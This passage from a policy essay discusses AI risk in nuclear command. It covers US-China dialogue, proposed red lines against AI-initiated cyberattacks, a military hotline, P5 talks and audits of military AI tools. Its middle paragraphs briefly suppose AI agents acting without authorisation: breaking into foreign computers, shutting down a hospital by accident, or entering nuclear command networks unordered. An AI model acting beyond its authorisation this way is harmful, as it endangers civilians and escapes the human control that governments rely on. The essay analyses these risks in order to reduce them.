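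The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Economic officials may be the right people to discuss commercial models, but nothing announced so far connects them with the officers who interpret missile warnings.

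The channel's most likely use is to explain an AI accident before the other side treats it as an attack. VOA quotes Triolo's example of an agent that breaks into foreign computers without authorisation, and another expert's example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would not correct a false warning inside one country's own system, the failure Saltini and Pan worry about most.

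Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The two delegations could write some without revealing secrets, and they would soon learn whether they define "incident" the same way.

### Red lines and a military hotline

Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang published more specific proposals shortly before the September summit. Both took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy,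 finance and health care.

These red lines address a danger that promises about launch decisions don't cover. An AI agent that enters a nuclear command network could look like the start of a first strike, even if nobody ordered it to. Each country could impose the ban on its own forces immediately and would benefit, because the ban would reduce the chance of accidentally provoking a war.

Sisson's version still permits a person to order such an attack, and the country under attack would have the same reason to fear for its weapons. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would be safer but harder to negotiate, because militaries want to be able to disable an enemy's missiles before launch.

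The ban would be almost impossible to verify in advance. After an intrusion, investigators might trace its source, but they probably couldn't tell whether a person or a program had started it. A government that had ordered the intrusion could blame its software, which would make it harder to believe a government whose software really had acted on its own.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity, another country might see the response as an attack, and the exchange could escalate before anyone understood it. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

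The United States and China have a poor record of communicating in crises. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, talks between their militaries on safety at sea stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, resumed only in April 2024, and were held again in Shanghai in November 2026. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon. China also suspended nuclear talks that had begun in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A channel that closes whenever relations worsen is likely to be unavailable when an accident is most dangerous.

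Better equipment would not fix this. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The two governments could try to agree in advance on a few short messages that a duty officer may send without seeking approval, such as "we did not order this and are investigating". Regular tests, which Gryazin recommends for all hotlines, would at least show whether anyone answers. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

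### Talks among the nuclear powers

Wider nuclear talks should also cover AI, since a mistaken Russian launch would be as dangerous as a Chinese or American one. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have met since 2010 in the P5 process. Officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, but none of the five governments has described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The meetings are infrequent and have never involved heads of state. When France, which chairs the process, set out its agenda in April, it mentioned "measures to reduce strategic risks" but did not name AI.

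Gryazin would add three topics, which are human control, communication about incidents, and how warning systems should treat AI-generated assessments. The last is the most useful because it concerns the information that reaches a leader before the decision. The five states could, for example, compare their rules for how much weight an officer may give to an AI assessment that no sensor supports, without exchanging code or sensor data. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea would not take part.

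The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but badly insufficient, since the P5 process already provides such a dialogue and has produced no tangible results on arms control. A Polish analysis, Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, points out that the declaration contains no timetable or verification, and that China made no separate commitment on AI in nuclear systems.

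The Polish analysis also explains why more transparency may be hard to get from China. Its arsenal of about 600 warheads is far smaller than the American or Russian one, and it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles have to survive an attack. Data that reassured the United States could also help it target those missiles. China is more likely to accept measures that don't reveal locations, such as launch notices and agreed messages.

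### Reporting and audits

Kimball wants military officials in every nuclear-armed state to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on what they have done to limit the risks. Independent auditors would then check whether the officials follow best practice.

Public information is now much vaguer. According to the Arms Control Association, the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and referred to the analysis of vast data streams, which could mean anything from maintenance records to missile warnings.

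A legislature could require such reports without waiting for other countries. They would mainly help expose function creep. If a tool moved from intelligence analysis one year to response options the next, legislators could ask who had approved the change. Foreign governments would learn less, because a state that wanted to mislead them could leave a program out.

Auditors with security clearances could detect that omission, at least for their own government. GAO's 1981 report on NORAD's computers shows that an outside body can examine a warning system and publish useful findings without revealing how to defeat it. An audit of nuclear AI could begin with an inventory, and the auditors could publish one number from it, the count of AI tools they found that the military had not listed.
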